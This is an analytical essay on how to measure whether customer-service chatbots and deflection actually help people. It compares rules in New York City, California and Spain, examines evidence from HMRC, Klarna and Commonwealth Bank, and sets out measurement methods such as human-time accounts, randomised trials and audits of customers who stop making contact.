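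The required logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or received an alternative. Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, points out that they would not show whether that person then corrected the charge or made the promised call.

Violators would pay fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one, and would owe restitution to the people they harmed. The department has to write a rule before it can act against a practice as "unconscionable", according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). A city bill introduced on 12 November would remove that requirement.

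Besides the Gartner survey, the city cited new research from the advocacy group Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (Protect Borrowers, 2026). Protect Borrowers campaigns for such rules and is not a neutral source, so the rule would have a firmer basis if the city collected its own figures on how often customers fail to reach help. The yearly counts could eventually supply some of these figures.

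The rule was still a proposal on 17 November, two days before its public hearing. Levine has said that when it takes effect depends on how many comments arrive, and that businesses will then get a transition period.

### The objections, and California's law

Business groups have made their main arguments against related measures. Tomkowitz (2026), testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce on a separate set of AI bills before New York's City Council, argued that broad definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could catch ordinary customer service tools that pose little risk (*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). That objection would be stronger against a rule that includes phone menus. But the purpose of this rule is to free trapped callers, and a phone menu can trap them as effectively as an AI can.

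California's bill drew more specific objections. A business coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce said in a letter (CalChamber, 2026) that artificial time limits would rush staff, cause errors and compromise data security. Seddon's similar argument against call-length targets deserves to be taken seriously, but the limits in the final law apply to waiting, not to the conversation, so a company with enough staff can meet them without hurrying anyone. An earlier version would have required a human within five minutes, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid.

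GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text, whose requirements begin on 1 January 2027. A business with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort either to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request or to give the customer an appointment within one business day. After that, it must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts hospitals and credit-reporting agencies, among others.

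The law's time limit starts when the customer asks for a human. In the refund example, the 14-minute queue would comply, and the 22 minutes the customer had already spent searching, chatting, checking and looking for a number would not count. The law also doesn't require companies to keep records of waits or appointments. One commenter on Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) predicted that companies would book a call for the next day and then claim that the customer hadn't picked up. Without records, a prosecutor would find that claim hard to disprove.

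### Spain's law

Spain has gone further in setting numerical standards. Its customer service law, Law 10/2025, came into force at the end of December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt, so the deadline is a few weeks away. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. Companies covered by the law may not rely on automated systems alone, and a customer who phones can ask for a person. They must answer 95% of such calls within three minutes on average and generally resolve complaints within 15 working days.

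| | What a business must meet | What it must record |
|---|---|---|
| New York City (proposed) | Disclosure at the start, and a single step to a queue for a human or a permitted alternative, with no fixed time limit | Yearly counts of interactions resolved without a transfer and of customers returning within 72 hours, plus logs of where each request for a human led |
| California (from January 2027) | A human within 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day, and no more than an hour on hold in total | Nothing specified |
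| Spain (deadline in late December 2026) | 95% of calls answered within three minutes on average, and most complaints resolved within 15 working days | The quality of its own service, subject to a yearly audit |

Of these standards, only Spain's deadline for complaints limits how long a business may take to settle the problem. California's one-hour limit comes closest to a cap on customers' time, but it covers only the time they spend waiting. None of the three sets of rules requires a company to contact customers who gave up.

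## What happened at HMRC, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, has been trying since at least 2012 to move people from its phone lines to its online services. It expected the online services to be easier to use and cheaper to run, and to free staff for harder problems. Auditors and members of Parliament examine its customer service every year, so there is far more evidence about its callers than about those of most companies. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia made bolder claims about AI but published much less evidence.

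In the years that auditors examined most closely, HMRC's digital service consisted mainly of online tax accounts, an app, recorded phone messages and a "digital assistant" launched in 2020. Most of it was not generative AI. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) describes the assistant as a predictive chatbot that is meant to direct people to the right guidance and can sometimes pass them to a webchat with staff. The case is good evidence of what happens when an organisation pushes people towards self-service before the self-service can deal with their problems, but we can infer little from it about how well a current language model would answer tax questions.

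### A third of calls deflected

HMRC deflects a call by playing a recorded message about its online services. The caller can still wait to speak to an adviser after a "soft" deflection, but not after a "hard" one.

| | 2019-20 | 2022-23 | 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 45.4m | 38.3m | 36.5m |
| Deflected | 11.0m | 9.5m | 12.3m |
| Ended with a "busy" message | 4.7m | 2.5m | 3.0m |
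| Abandoned in the queue | 3.3m | 5.8m | 4.9m |
| Answered by an adviser | 26.3m | 20.5m | 16.3m |
| Average handling time | 11m 24s | 13m 48s | 15m 4s |

The last column is based on the first eleven months of that year, with call numbers scaled up to a full year. By then about a third of calls ended in deflection, up from a quarter before. HMRC didn't know how many of these callers then succeeded online, because it couldn't track customers across channels.

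Only 28% of callers who heard a deflection message were satisfied, against 63% of those who spoke to an adviser. Some of that gap is probably due to irritation at not reaching a human rather than a failure to solve the problem. But in a 2022 survey of people who had used both the phone and the online services, 69% had phoned because they couldn't resolve their issue online. A message recommending the website would have sent them back to a service they had already tried without success.

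HMRC's main phone target excludes these callers. The target is to answer 85% of "adviser attempts", meaning calls from people who heard the automated messages and still chose to speak to someone. HMRC managed 67% in 2023-24, but advisers answered only 45% of all calls. The second figure is lower because it includes the 12.3 million deflected calls. HMRC could therefore have hit its target that year without answering more calls, by deflecting about five million of the callers who gave up or heard the busy message. There is no evidence that it deflected people for this reason, though the National Audit Office notes that HMRC expected its reported phone performance to improve when it closed or restricted some helplines in 2023.

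### Slightly less work, much more waiting

HMRC advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20, but the time they spent on calls fell by only 6%, from 5.0 to 4.7 million hours, because the average call took 21% longer. The auditors suggest three possible reasons: simple queries had moved online, advisers had become less efficient, or customers who finally got through were raising several issues at once. HMRC couldn't say how much each contributed.

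The published figures allow a rough check on the first explanation. Advisers answered 5.8 million fewer calls and spent about 17 million fewer minutes on them. If the remaining calls were exactly as long as before, the ones that disappeared must have averaged about three minutes each, including the time advisers spent writing notes afterwards. A call to ask for a National Insurance number might be that short, but it seems unlikely that 5.8 million calls averaged so little. Something else probably made calls longer too, possibly people's tax affairs becoming more complicated. The number of higher-rate taxpayers rose by 38% over the period. The same calculation for the following year gives an average of nine minutes for the calls that disappeared, so a change in the mix of calls could easily explain that year's increase in call length.

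Meanwhile, the time that customers and their accountants spent waiting for an adviser more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.0 million hours. HMRC saved about 0.3 million hours of staff time while its customers waited an extra 3.8 million. Staff time and waiting time together rose from 19 minutes per answered call in 2019-20 to 34 minutes in 2022-23, not counting the time customers spent talking. This is only part of a human-time account, because it leaves out the many people who settled things online and never rang. The online services also didn't cause all the waiting, since HMRC had trouble with staff sickness and had to lend people to work on Brexit and the pandemic.

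Callers who got through to HMRC in the first eleven months of 2023-24 had waited nearly 23 minutes on average, up from five in 2018-19. HMRC also cut off callers once they had waited 70 minutes. It did this to 43,690 calls in those eleven months, which adds up to about 51,000 hours of waiting without getting through.

The National Audit Office describes a spiral in which HMRC couldn't keep up with phone calls, fell behind on its letters as a result, and so created more demand. In 2023 HMRC tried to break out of it with a three-month closure of its helpline for Self Assessment, the system for people who file their own tax returns. This freed 350 staff for other work. HMRC considered the closure a success because people still filed and paid, but its evaluation didn't adequately assess what happened to those who needed help. In March 2024 HMRC announced further restrictions on its helplines,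 then withdrew them a day later after an outcry.

### What HMRC counts as failure demand

HMRC estimated that 72% of calls in 2023-24 were failure demand, up from 65% in 2018-19. It defines the term almost exactly as Seddon does but applies it more broadly, including calls arising from customers' own errors that led to a penalty, and calls to chase progress even when HMRC was still within its target time. Livermore (2025), a Treasury minister, told Parliament in *Revenue and Customs* that the figure can also include calls about something the customer could theoretically have found online. So a call from someone who doesn't understand a tax rule could count as failure demand, although explaining tax is surely part of HMRC's job. The 72% is therefore a poor guide to how often HMRC made a mistake.

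In the answer, Livermore gives a share for each of three years and says that no figures exist before 2022-23. That is hard to reconcile with the auditors' 65% for 2018-19, so the later series is safer to use. The number of calls for the final year comes from *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026), published by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

| | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
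|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 38.3m | 36.5m | 33.5m |
| Share that was failure demand | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Failure demand | 26.8m | 26.3m | 25.5m |
| All other calls | 11.5m | 10.2m | 8.0m |

The bottom two rows are calculated by assuming that the percentages apply to every call received. If so, failure demand fell by about 5% in two years while other calls fell by 30%. Its share rose because other calls fell faster, so the rise doesn't mean that HMRC was failing people more often. HMRC had predicted the rise because it expected online services to take over routine transactions first. The small fall in calls about failures, however broadly defined, is still discouraging.

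To reduce these calls, HMRC would need to know what causes them. It knew that at least 13% of all calls were from people chasing progress, and that about 9% had to be transferred because they had reached the wrong team, but it had no figures for the other categories or for what they cost. The auditors recommended counting the failures caused by HMRC separately from those caused by customers. When asked in Parliament a year later for a similar breakdown and the cost, Livermore supplied only the totals.

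### Testing the chatbot

People used HMRC's digital assistant 4.5 million times in the first eleven months of 2023-24, up from 1.9 million in all of 2022-23. HMRC reported that 66% of users in 2022-23 did not ask for a human on webchat. That is a containment rate, so it doesn't show how many users solved their problem. The assistant could also offer a human only when one was available.

The auditors tested it with 53 routine tax queries. It could answer simple ones, but a customer would probably have needed an adviser for about half of the 53, including questions about fairly common situations such as having several jobs or income from abroad.

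The auditors chose their queries, and real users may have asked easier ones, so the difference between the two figures does not show that a sixth of users left without the help they needed. With only 53 queries, the result could also easily be off by more than ten percentage points. The test still gave a better idea of what the assistant could do than millions of logged sessions had, because the auditors judged whether each answer was enough.

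### The digital containment indicator

HMRC also has a more ambitious measure, called digital containment. It counts the people who use the app or the online Personal Tax Account and then don't phone within seven days. When the auditors looked at it, the measure covered five main helplines and didn't account for people who wrote a letter instead.

According to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), the share of people who didn't call rose from 93.8% in 2022-23 to 97.4% in 2025-26, which means the share who did call fell by more than half.

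But most people don't phone the tax office in any given week. HMRC has about 40 million individual customers and received 29.1 million calls in 2025-26. If each call came from a different customer and the calls were spread evenly over the year, about 1.4% of customers would call each week. Customers who had never opened the app would then have a "containment rate" of about 98.6%, higher than that of the people who used it.

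People tend to open the app when they have something to sort out, and without it many more than 2.6% of them might have rung, so the figure doesn't mean that the app is useless or causes calls. The indicator doesn't measure how many more would have rung. Its improvement is also ambiguous, because the number of app users more than tripled over the same period, from 2.3 million to 7.6 million. If many of the new users only wanted to look up a tax code, the rate would have improved even if the app had become no better at solving problems. Following people who started a particular task would be more informative. For example, fewer than a third of customers who started an online claim for tax relief on work expenses in 2023-24 completed it.

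### The recovery, and who gets credit for it

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took up the auditors' findings in January 2025 and said that HMRC's phone service had worsened further, with advisers answering 66.4% of attempts to reach them (Wired-Gov, *HMRC accused of deliberately poor service and damage to public confidence*, 2025). The committee also accused HMRC of being "too willing to let its telephone services fail" in the hope of forcing people online. Jim Harra, then head of HMRC, called the accusation "completely baseless" (Markson, *PAC chair defends criticism of HMRC’s customer service approach*, 2025).

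The word "fail" probably goes too far, since there is no sign that HMRC wanted people to wait 23 minutes. But "completely baseless" is also hard to accept, because the auditors had already found that HMRC was restricting its phone service to manage its workload, and that it felt it had no choice but to close lines and force people to use digital services. *HMRC rejects recommendations to improve customer service performance* (Dunton, 2025) reports that HMRC later rejected several of the committee's recommendations.

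HMRC's phone service then improved. In 2025-26 advisers answered 85.1% of call attempts, just above the target, which HMRC had last met in 2017-18. The average wait fell from 18 minutes 38 seconds to 12 minutes 35 seconds. Calls also fell by 13%, so HMRC does not seem to have simply redirected the same callers.

HMRC credits better online services and guidance, along with extra funding that paid for more advisers, but it doesn't separate their effects. More advisers alone would have cut the number of calls by reducing redials. HMRC also stopped handling tax credits in April 2025, which removed a category of questions. The year's results don't prove that digital services can replace advisers, because HMRC was adding advisers at the time.

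It is also unclear whether more people got what they needed. The share of customers who said they had achieved what they wanted was 85.6%, against 85.5% the year before. Overall satisfaction fell from 79.7% to 79.4%, and the average time to answer a complaint rose from 27 days to 40. The 85.1% still excludes anyone deflected before reaching the queue, so a reader would also need the number of deflected calls to compare it properly with earlier years.

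Accountants, who deal with HMRC constantly, were less satisfied. In a six-week study published in December 2024, ICAEW and the Chartered Institute of Taxation found that members who got through fully resolved their query only 34% of the time. The study predates the recovery, and accountants probably bring harder problems than most callers. The two bodies planned to repeat it in late 2026, which should help to show whether the answers have improved as well as become quicker.

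HMRC now uses generative AI mostly to help its staff. It has piloted a tool that summarises calls as they happen, and it is helping to develop a chatbot that answers questions from the government's published guidance. Its current head, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that he expected HMRC to be about the same size in 2030, with AI assisting staff rather than replacing them (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC perm sec says AI adoption won’t reduce staff numbers*). That is a big change from early 2024, when HMRC needed to cut its customer service workforce by 14% in one year to stay within its budget. The auditors had advised it to cut staff only once there was evidence that a new service reduced the work.

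### Child Benefit, a better example

HMRC's most convincing success is its online Child Benefit service, which involves no chatbot. Until 2023, parents claimed the benefit largely on paper. They can now claim and manage it online, and HMRC received 570,000 online claims in the first eleven months of 2023-24.

Parents who post a form can't tell whether anyone has opened it, so many will ring to ask. The new service texts them about the progress of their claim and also shows information online, which removes the reason for the call. Other HMRC services lacked this. For example, a business registering for VAT could find out how long registration usually took but couldn't track its own application.

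The National Audit Office cited the service as good practice and expected it to produce significant savings. It passes more of the tests in the earlier sections than anything else HMRC had introduced, because it completes the transaction and deals with a known cause of repeat contacts. But the savings were only expected, so a firmer verdict would require the number of calls per claim before and after the change, and the staff time spent on each claim.

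A good form also can't prevent failures elsewhere. In 2025-26 HMRC apologised after its checks for error and fraud harmed some Child Benefit customers. Some of them presumably had to contact HMRC to put things right.

### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna made the best-known claim about a customer service assistant built on a large language model. In February 2024 it announced results from the assistant's first month, which OpenAI, the model's supplier, also publicised. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing as much work as 700 full-time human agents, with similar customer satisfaction. It also said that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

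Klarna deserves credit for reporting repeat inquiries, since many companies report only containment. But it is unclear what the 25% drop means, because its effect depends on the starting rate. By the formula given earlier, a fall from 20% of contacts to 15% would cut total contacts by about 6%, while a fall from 40% to 30% would cut them by 14%. It is also unclear how long Klarna waited for customers to return, or whether it counted those who phoned instead. After one month, it could not have followed most customers for 30 days. And if Klarna compared the assistant's chats with those that went to humans, the assistant would have looked better simply because it had the easier problems.

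The 700 figure describes an amount of work, not how many people lost their jobs. At 160 hours a month, 700 people work 6.7 million minutes, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. That is surprisingly little, since customers had previously needed 11 minutes per chat. Both figures could be right if human agents usually handled three or four chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included waiting for a reply. But a reader who multiplied 2.3 million chats by 11 minutes would conclude that the assistant had replaced about 2,600 people.

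Klarna's staffing in 2025 gives another reason to distinguish the share of chats from the share of work. In May of that year the company was still outsourcing customer service to "the few thousand human agents", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. By then Klarna said its assistant did the work of 800 agents. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the assistant was doing about a fifth of the total work, even though it had started out with two thirds of the chats. The comparison is rough because some of those people may have been answering phones or emails, but the result is what one would expect if the assistant took mostly quick questions.

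An outside test suggests the same. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who found the assistant "underwhelming". It recited the company's documentation accurately and quickly passed Orosz to a human. One person's test can't show what happened in 2.3 million chats, but it raises the question of whether Klarna's two-thirds figure included chats that the assistant began and a human finished.

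### Klarna's supposed reversal

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He said Klarna would invest in human support and make sure customers could always reach a person. Many reports presented this as a retreat from AI.

Ivanova reports that the new scheme, in which people work remotely and choose their own hours, had only two human agents at that point. Klarna hoped the scheme would eventually replace the outsourced staff, so the initial plan did not necessarily mean employing more people. A spokesperson said the company was "still AI-first" and was otherwise not replacing employees who left.

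The assistant's workload kept growing. CXM (2025) reports that by November Klarna estimated it was doing the work of 853 full-time human agents and saving about $60 million, so the story that Klarna tried AI, failed and went back to humans is wrong. But Siemiatkowski's admission about quality is important because the original figures showed no problem. Customer satisfaction was supposedly as high as with human agents, and repeat inquiries were down.

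One explanation is that these averages hid the difficult cases. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski later said AI often did better on basic tasks, such as checking the status of a payment, while customers with complex problems were happier with a skilled human. If most chats are basic, average satisfaction can be high even when people with a disputed payment get poor service. Publishing satisfaction and repeat contacts for each type of problem would show whether this happened.

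Siemiatkowski also conceded that Klarna's phone menus and help pages had not been especially good before it launched the assistant. March suggests that this is why other companies have struggled to match Klarna's results. That seems right to me, because some of the 2.3 million chats were probably about questions that a clear help page could have answered, and a company that already has one would gain less from the same assistant.

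At the end of 2025 Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 while its revenue had roughly doubled, and it credited AI. But headcount includes engineers, marketers and all other employees, and it doesn't normally include outsourced human agents, so it could halve without any change in how many people answer Klarna's customers. The later figures on agents and savings describe how much work the assistant does, and none of them updates the 25% fall in repeat inquiries.

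### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia retracted a claim about its voice bot roughly a month after making it. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing the bot to handle incoming calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, said instead that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

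In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It said its original assessment had not adequately considered everything relevant to the business, and that the 45 jobs were not redundant. The workers could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave. The union saw this as proof that the bank had used AI as cover for cutting jobs, a motive the bank did not admit.

The two claims about calls could both be true. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, human agents would have had 1,000 extra calls even though the bot was saving them work. The bank might then have avoided hiring people, but it could not have spared any existing staff. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without weekly figures for all calls, including those that went from the bot to a human.

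The bank's own number was also weak support for cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week supply 1,710 hours, so 2,000 calls would have to take about 51 minutes each to free up that much time. At a more ordinary ten minutes, they would take 333 hours, or the time of about nine people working without a pause between calls. Allowing for breaks, training and quiet periods might raise that to 12 or 15 people. The bank may have had other reasons to think it could do without the rest.

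### Cases without a comparison group

Nobody knows how many calls HMRC, Klarna or Commonwealth Bank would have received without their new systems. Annual calls to HMRC fell by 8.9 million between 2019-20 and 2023-24, while use of its online services rose sharply. But over the same period, the number of people calling or writing about benefits and tax credits fell by 5.4 million, mainly because another department was taking over most of those claimants. The 5.4 million includes people who wrote instead of calling, so it can't be subtracted from the 8.9 million. Still, a large part of the fall in calls may have had nothing to do with the online services.

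Cases like these can disprove a claim more easily than they can measure an effect. Commonwealth Bank's reversal shows that the 45 jobs were still needed, whatever the bot was doing. HMRC couldn't count deflected callers as successes because it couldn't trace them. Neither finding requires a comparison group. Klarna's $60 million, however, is an estimate of what the company would otherwise have spent, so its reliability depends on assumptions about what staffing, call volumes and help pages would have been like without the assistant.

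The three cases are also unrepresentative. Klarna's became famous because the company boasted about it, Commonwealth Bank's because a union fought it, and HMRC's because auditors have the right to examine it. A company whose assistant does a decent job, or annoys people without drawing attention, rarely leaves a public record. Two embarrassing cases and one mixed one are therefore weak evidence that most deployments go badly.

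HMRC deflected about 12 million calls in a year and learned almost nothing about what happened next. It could have obtained much better evidence with little extra effort. It already decided which calls to deflect, so for queries that seemed suitable for the website, it could have chosen at random which callers heard the hard deflection and which could wait for an adviser. Comparing the two groups' later calls, letters and tax records would have shown how many people managed online. Alibaba's random assignment of staff made its results easier to interpret in a similar way.

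## Counting all the human time: measures and experiments

If HMRC had chosen at random which callers to deflect, it would still have had to decide which outcomes to compare. Counting only later phone calls would miss people who wrote a letter instead, or who gave up and paid the wrong tax. A human-time account covers more of these cases by following a batch of problems, such as everything customers raised in March, until somebody settles each one or the customer stops trying.

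### Building the account

The account has three entries:

- Staff minutes per solved problem. These include first contacts, repeats, reviewing and repairing the assistant's work, and upkeep such as testing it and correcting its instructions.
- Customer minutes per solved problem, including time with the assistant, in queues and talking to staff.
- The number of problems that nobody solved.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 problems a month and eventually solves them all. Each contact takes eight minutes of staff time and 12 minutes of the customer's, including the wait. A quarter of contacts lead to another, so by the formula for repeats there are 10,000/(1 − 0.25), or 13,333, contacts.

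It then introduces an assistant, and every customer spends six minutes with it first. The assistant hands off 3,000 customers and contains the other 7,000. Of those 7,000, it solves the problems of 4,000, while 2,000 call later and 1,000 give up. Staff now have 5,000 cases, which are harder on average and take 11 staff minutes and 15 customer minutes per contact. A quarter of these contacts lead to another, making 6,667 contacts in all. Upkeep takes 5,000 staff minutes.

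| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff minutes on contacts | 106,667 | 73,333 |
| Staff minutes on upkeep | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total staff minutes | 106,667 | 78,333 |
| Customer minutes with the assistant | 0 | 60,000 |
| Customer minutes on contacts with staff | 160,000 | 100,000 |
| Total customer minutes | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Problems solved | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Staff minutes per solved problem | 10.7 | 8.7 |
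| Customer minutes per solved problem | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| Unsolved problems | 0 | 1,000 |

The containment rate is 70%, but staff time falls by only 27%. Customers spend as much time as before, and 1,000 of them leave without getting what they came for.

Those 1,000 people also account for about half of the saving. If they had all called, staff would have spent another 14,667 minutes on them. Staff time would then have fallen by 13%, and customer time would have risen by 12.5%.

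The account divides total minutes by total problems because averaging the change on each task can give a different answer. In an example from Lijo, the average task takes 21% longer with AI, but total hours fall by 10% because the tool saves most on the longest tasks. A manager planning shifts needs to know the total hours.

### What a single total hides

Staff and customer time together come to 26.7 minutes per solved problem before the assistant and 26.5 after. The total is nearly the same even though the company has moved work from its staff to its customers and stopped helping a tenth of them.

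Adding up minutes also assumes that a minute is worth the same to everybody. A company can schedule and pay for a human agent's time, but nobody pays for a customer's. Minutes also can't measure the loss of a refund that never arrives. Similarly, Lijo keeps money separate from minutes because the exchange rate between them depends on the situation, so the assistant's software fees should be listed separately. A company that wants one number for a decision can still choose weights and combine the figures, as long as it reports them separately first.

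Like the resolution rate, the averages can look worse after a useful repair. Suppose the company fixes a confusing bill, which prevents 2,000 of the problems that the assistant was solving. Staff time stays at 78,333 minutes and customers save 12,000 minutes, but staff time per solved problem rises from 8.7 to 11.2 minutes because the count of solved problems no longer includes these easy ones. Publishing the totals and the number of problems per 1,000 customers prevents readers from mistaking the repair for a decline in performance.

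### When the assistant is clearly good or bad

Deployments with the same containment rate can have very different results. In every row of the next table, the assistant contains 7,000 of the 10,000 customers, and everything else is as in the example.

| What happens to the 7,000 | Staff time | Customer time | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 solved, 1,000 call later | Down 40% | Down 12.5% | 0 |
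| 4,000 solved, 2,000 call later, 1,000 give up | Down 27% | No change | 1,000 |
| 2,000 solved, 4,000 call later, 1,000 give up | Up 1% | Up 25% | 1,000 |

The top row is an improvement by any measure, and the bottom row is a failure. If nobody gives up, the assistant has to solve about 3,070 problems before the company saves staff time, and 5,000 before customers save any time. Between those two numbers, the company saves staff time while its customers lose time.

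These figures are based on 11 minutes per staffed contact, which is a simplification because an assistant that solves 6,000 problems would probably leave harder ones for staff. But even at 13 minutes per contact, staff time in the top row would fall by 30%.

Some changes save time without affecting containment. If the assistant made the 3,000 handoffs after one minute instead of six, customers would save 15,000 minutes. Company size also matters, because upkeep doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of customers. With 1,000 problems a month and the same 5,000 minutes of upkeep, the assistant in the original example would increase staff time by 16%.

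### Withholding the assistant at random

The "before" column in a real account is only a guess at what would have happened without the assistant, because demand changes with season, products and prices. A company can get a better comparison by offering the assistant to a random group of customers and keeping the others on the old service for the same period.

An experiment should assign people rather than chats, so that anyone who comes back gets the same treatment. It can then count every later call, email and chat per 1,000 people in each group. This largely avoids having to decide which contacts concern the same problem, since unrelated contacts should be about equally common in both groups. Staff still have to identify callers, and do so equally well for everyone.

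The tools for such tests already exist. Google Cloud's *CCAI Platform conversational agent A/B testing* explains how to try a new version of an assistant on a share of traffic, such as 10%, to make sure it doesn't harm containment. The random split is sound, but if containment is the main test, a version that makes people give up could win.

A comparison should include everyone offered the assistant, even those who ignore it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week experiment at Alibaba in early 2024. The company randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 new customer service workers to receive a tool that suggested a diagnosis and a solution during chats. Workers with the tool used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and 18% never used them. Those who used it most tended to have lower ratings and longer chats to begin with, so comparing users with non-users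 would have made the tool look worse than it was.

Access to the tool shortened chats by 1.1% on average. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using the suggestions to always using them would shorten chats by about 4%, at least for workers who started using the tool when they got access. A company deciding whether to buy the tool needs the 1.1% figure, because the company pays for access. The 4% estimate is more relevant to deciding whether to train workers to use the tool more.

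Overall, customers' ratings rose slightly, and the share who came back about the same issue within three days did not change. Among the fifth of workers with the best earlier ratings, however, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, possibly because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

Averages across types of problem can mislead in the same way. In the later Alibaba trial, Wang and colleagues found that the average rating held steady while ratings fell sharply for chats the AI was eligible to handle. A company should sort problems by type from the customer's first message, before the assistant replies, rather than by how the chat went. Recording which types are failure demand would also show whether the company is fixing causes or just answering questions about them.

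The choice of comparison group matters as much as random assignment. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chatbot raised sales by 16.3% in an experiment with about 44,600 customers who had questions before buying. The comparison group got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. This is good evidence that shoppers buy more when they get an answer, but we can learn little from it about replacing people with chatbots, because neither group could talk to a human.

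### How long to keep watching

Most trials of assistants last a few weeks, and the effects can change after that. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecoms company that replaced its phone menu with a voice assistant. Demand for human service rose only temporarily, while complaints stayed lower, so a trial that ended early would have made the assistant look worse than it was.

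*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) followed borrowers who had missed a payment to a Chinese consumer lender. The lender randomly chose some to receive calls from an AI for the first few days and from humans after that, while humans called the others throughout. By day five, the lender had collected less from the AI group, a gap of 12% of the overdue amount. The gap shrank to 0.8% by day 30, and someone running a one-month trial might have dismissed it. But it barely shrank further over the next 11 months, and borrowers whom the AI had called were one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

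Those callers date from around 2021, and the result may not apply to better ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes experiments in which an AI debt collector collected 49 to 94% more than humans when it did not disclose that it was an AI and displayed an emotion that suited the context. Other companies can learn more from the design of the lender's experiment than from its result about AI.

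An upgrade to the lender's AI also shows why the measurement has to cover every stage. The new version collected three percentage points more in the first five days, but it left harder cases for the human callers, who collected three points less on day six. The total hardly changed, although the AI would have seemed better and the callers worse if each had been judged alone.

### Auditing silent cases

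In the worked example, the company sees only that 5,000 customers made no further contact, and doesn't know that 4,000 had their problem solved and 1,000 gave up. Ratings won't separate these groups, since customers rated only about 15% of chats in the experiment Ni and colleagues describe.

As in the retailer's follow-up described earlier, the company can check its own records and then contact a random sample. If it reaches 400 of the 5,000 and a fifth of them have given up, it can estimate that 800 to 1,200 gave up in all. At five minutes each, the 400 calls take 2,000 staff minutes, or 7% of the time the assistant saved.

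Missing responses can add more uncertainty than the limited sample size does. If 100 of the 400 people don't answer, the company would learn more by trying them again than by phoning 400 new people. It should also audit silent customers who dealt only with humans, because some of them will have given up too. The auditor shouldn't know which group a customer was in.

One of the few large audits comes from England's health service. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) traced people in Bradford who rang the NHS 111 helpline and hung up before anyone assessed them. Analysts identified about 80% of these callers from other calls they had made, and researchers then looked for hospital visits in linked records without names.

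| | Hung up | Assessed by the helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Callers' first calls | 19,056 | 168,609 |
| Went to an emergency department within 72 hours | 7.2% | 21% |
| Went and needed its facilities | 5.8% | 18% |
| Typical time to a visit that needed those facilities | 10 hours | 8 hours |

A containment measure would count the 19,056 as calls that took no adviser's time. The audit found that 1,099 of them led to a hospital visit that the patient needed. Most callers who hung up did not go to an emergency department, which could mean that they got better, saw a family doctor or went without care.

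Pilbery and colleagues think that assessment helps people with serious problems reach hospital sooner. This is plausible, but the table can't prove it, because people who hang up may be less ill than those who wait. The callers who hung up were also somewhat more likely to live in the poorest areas, which an organisation would miss if it counted only abandoned calls.

### Why a shared queue spoils the comparison

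Random assignment relies on the assumption that giving one customer the assistant doesn't affect another. This assumption fails when customers with and without the assistant end up in the same queue for a human.

Suppose one human agent takes three minutes per call on average and so can handle 20 calls an hour. Eighteen people an hour have a problem. An assistant would settle half of the problems it sees, and everyone else calls. If calls arrive at random and vary a lot in length, a special case of the queueing formula given earlier applies:

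average wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of calls that arrive per hour and μ is the number the agent can handle.

| Who gets the assistant | Calls per hour | Average wait for callers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 27 minutes |
| A random half | 13.5 | 6 minutes |
| Everybody | 9 | 2.5 minutes |

In the trial, people without the assistant wait six minutes, and people with it wait three on average because half of them never call. The average wait would be 27 minutes if nobody had the assistant and just over one minute if everybody did, so the true saving is about 26 minutes per person. The company would conclude from the trial that the assistant saves only three.

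The error can also hide harm. If the assistant confuses people and their calls take longer, everyone in the queue waits longer, including the comparison group. The two groups then look similar even though the service has got worse for both.

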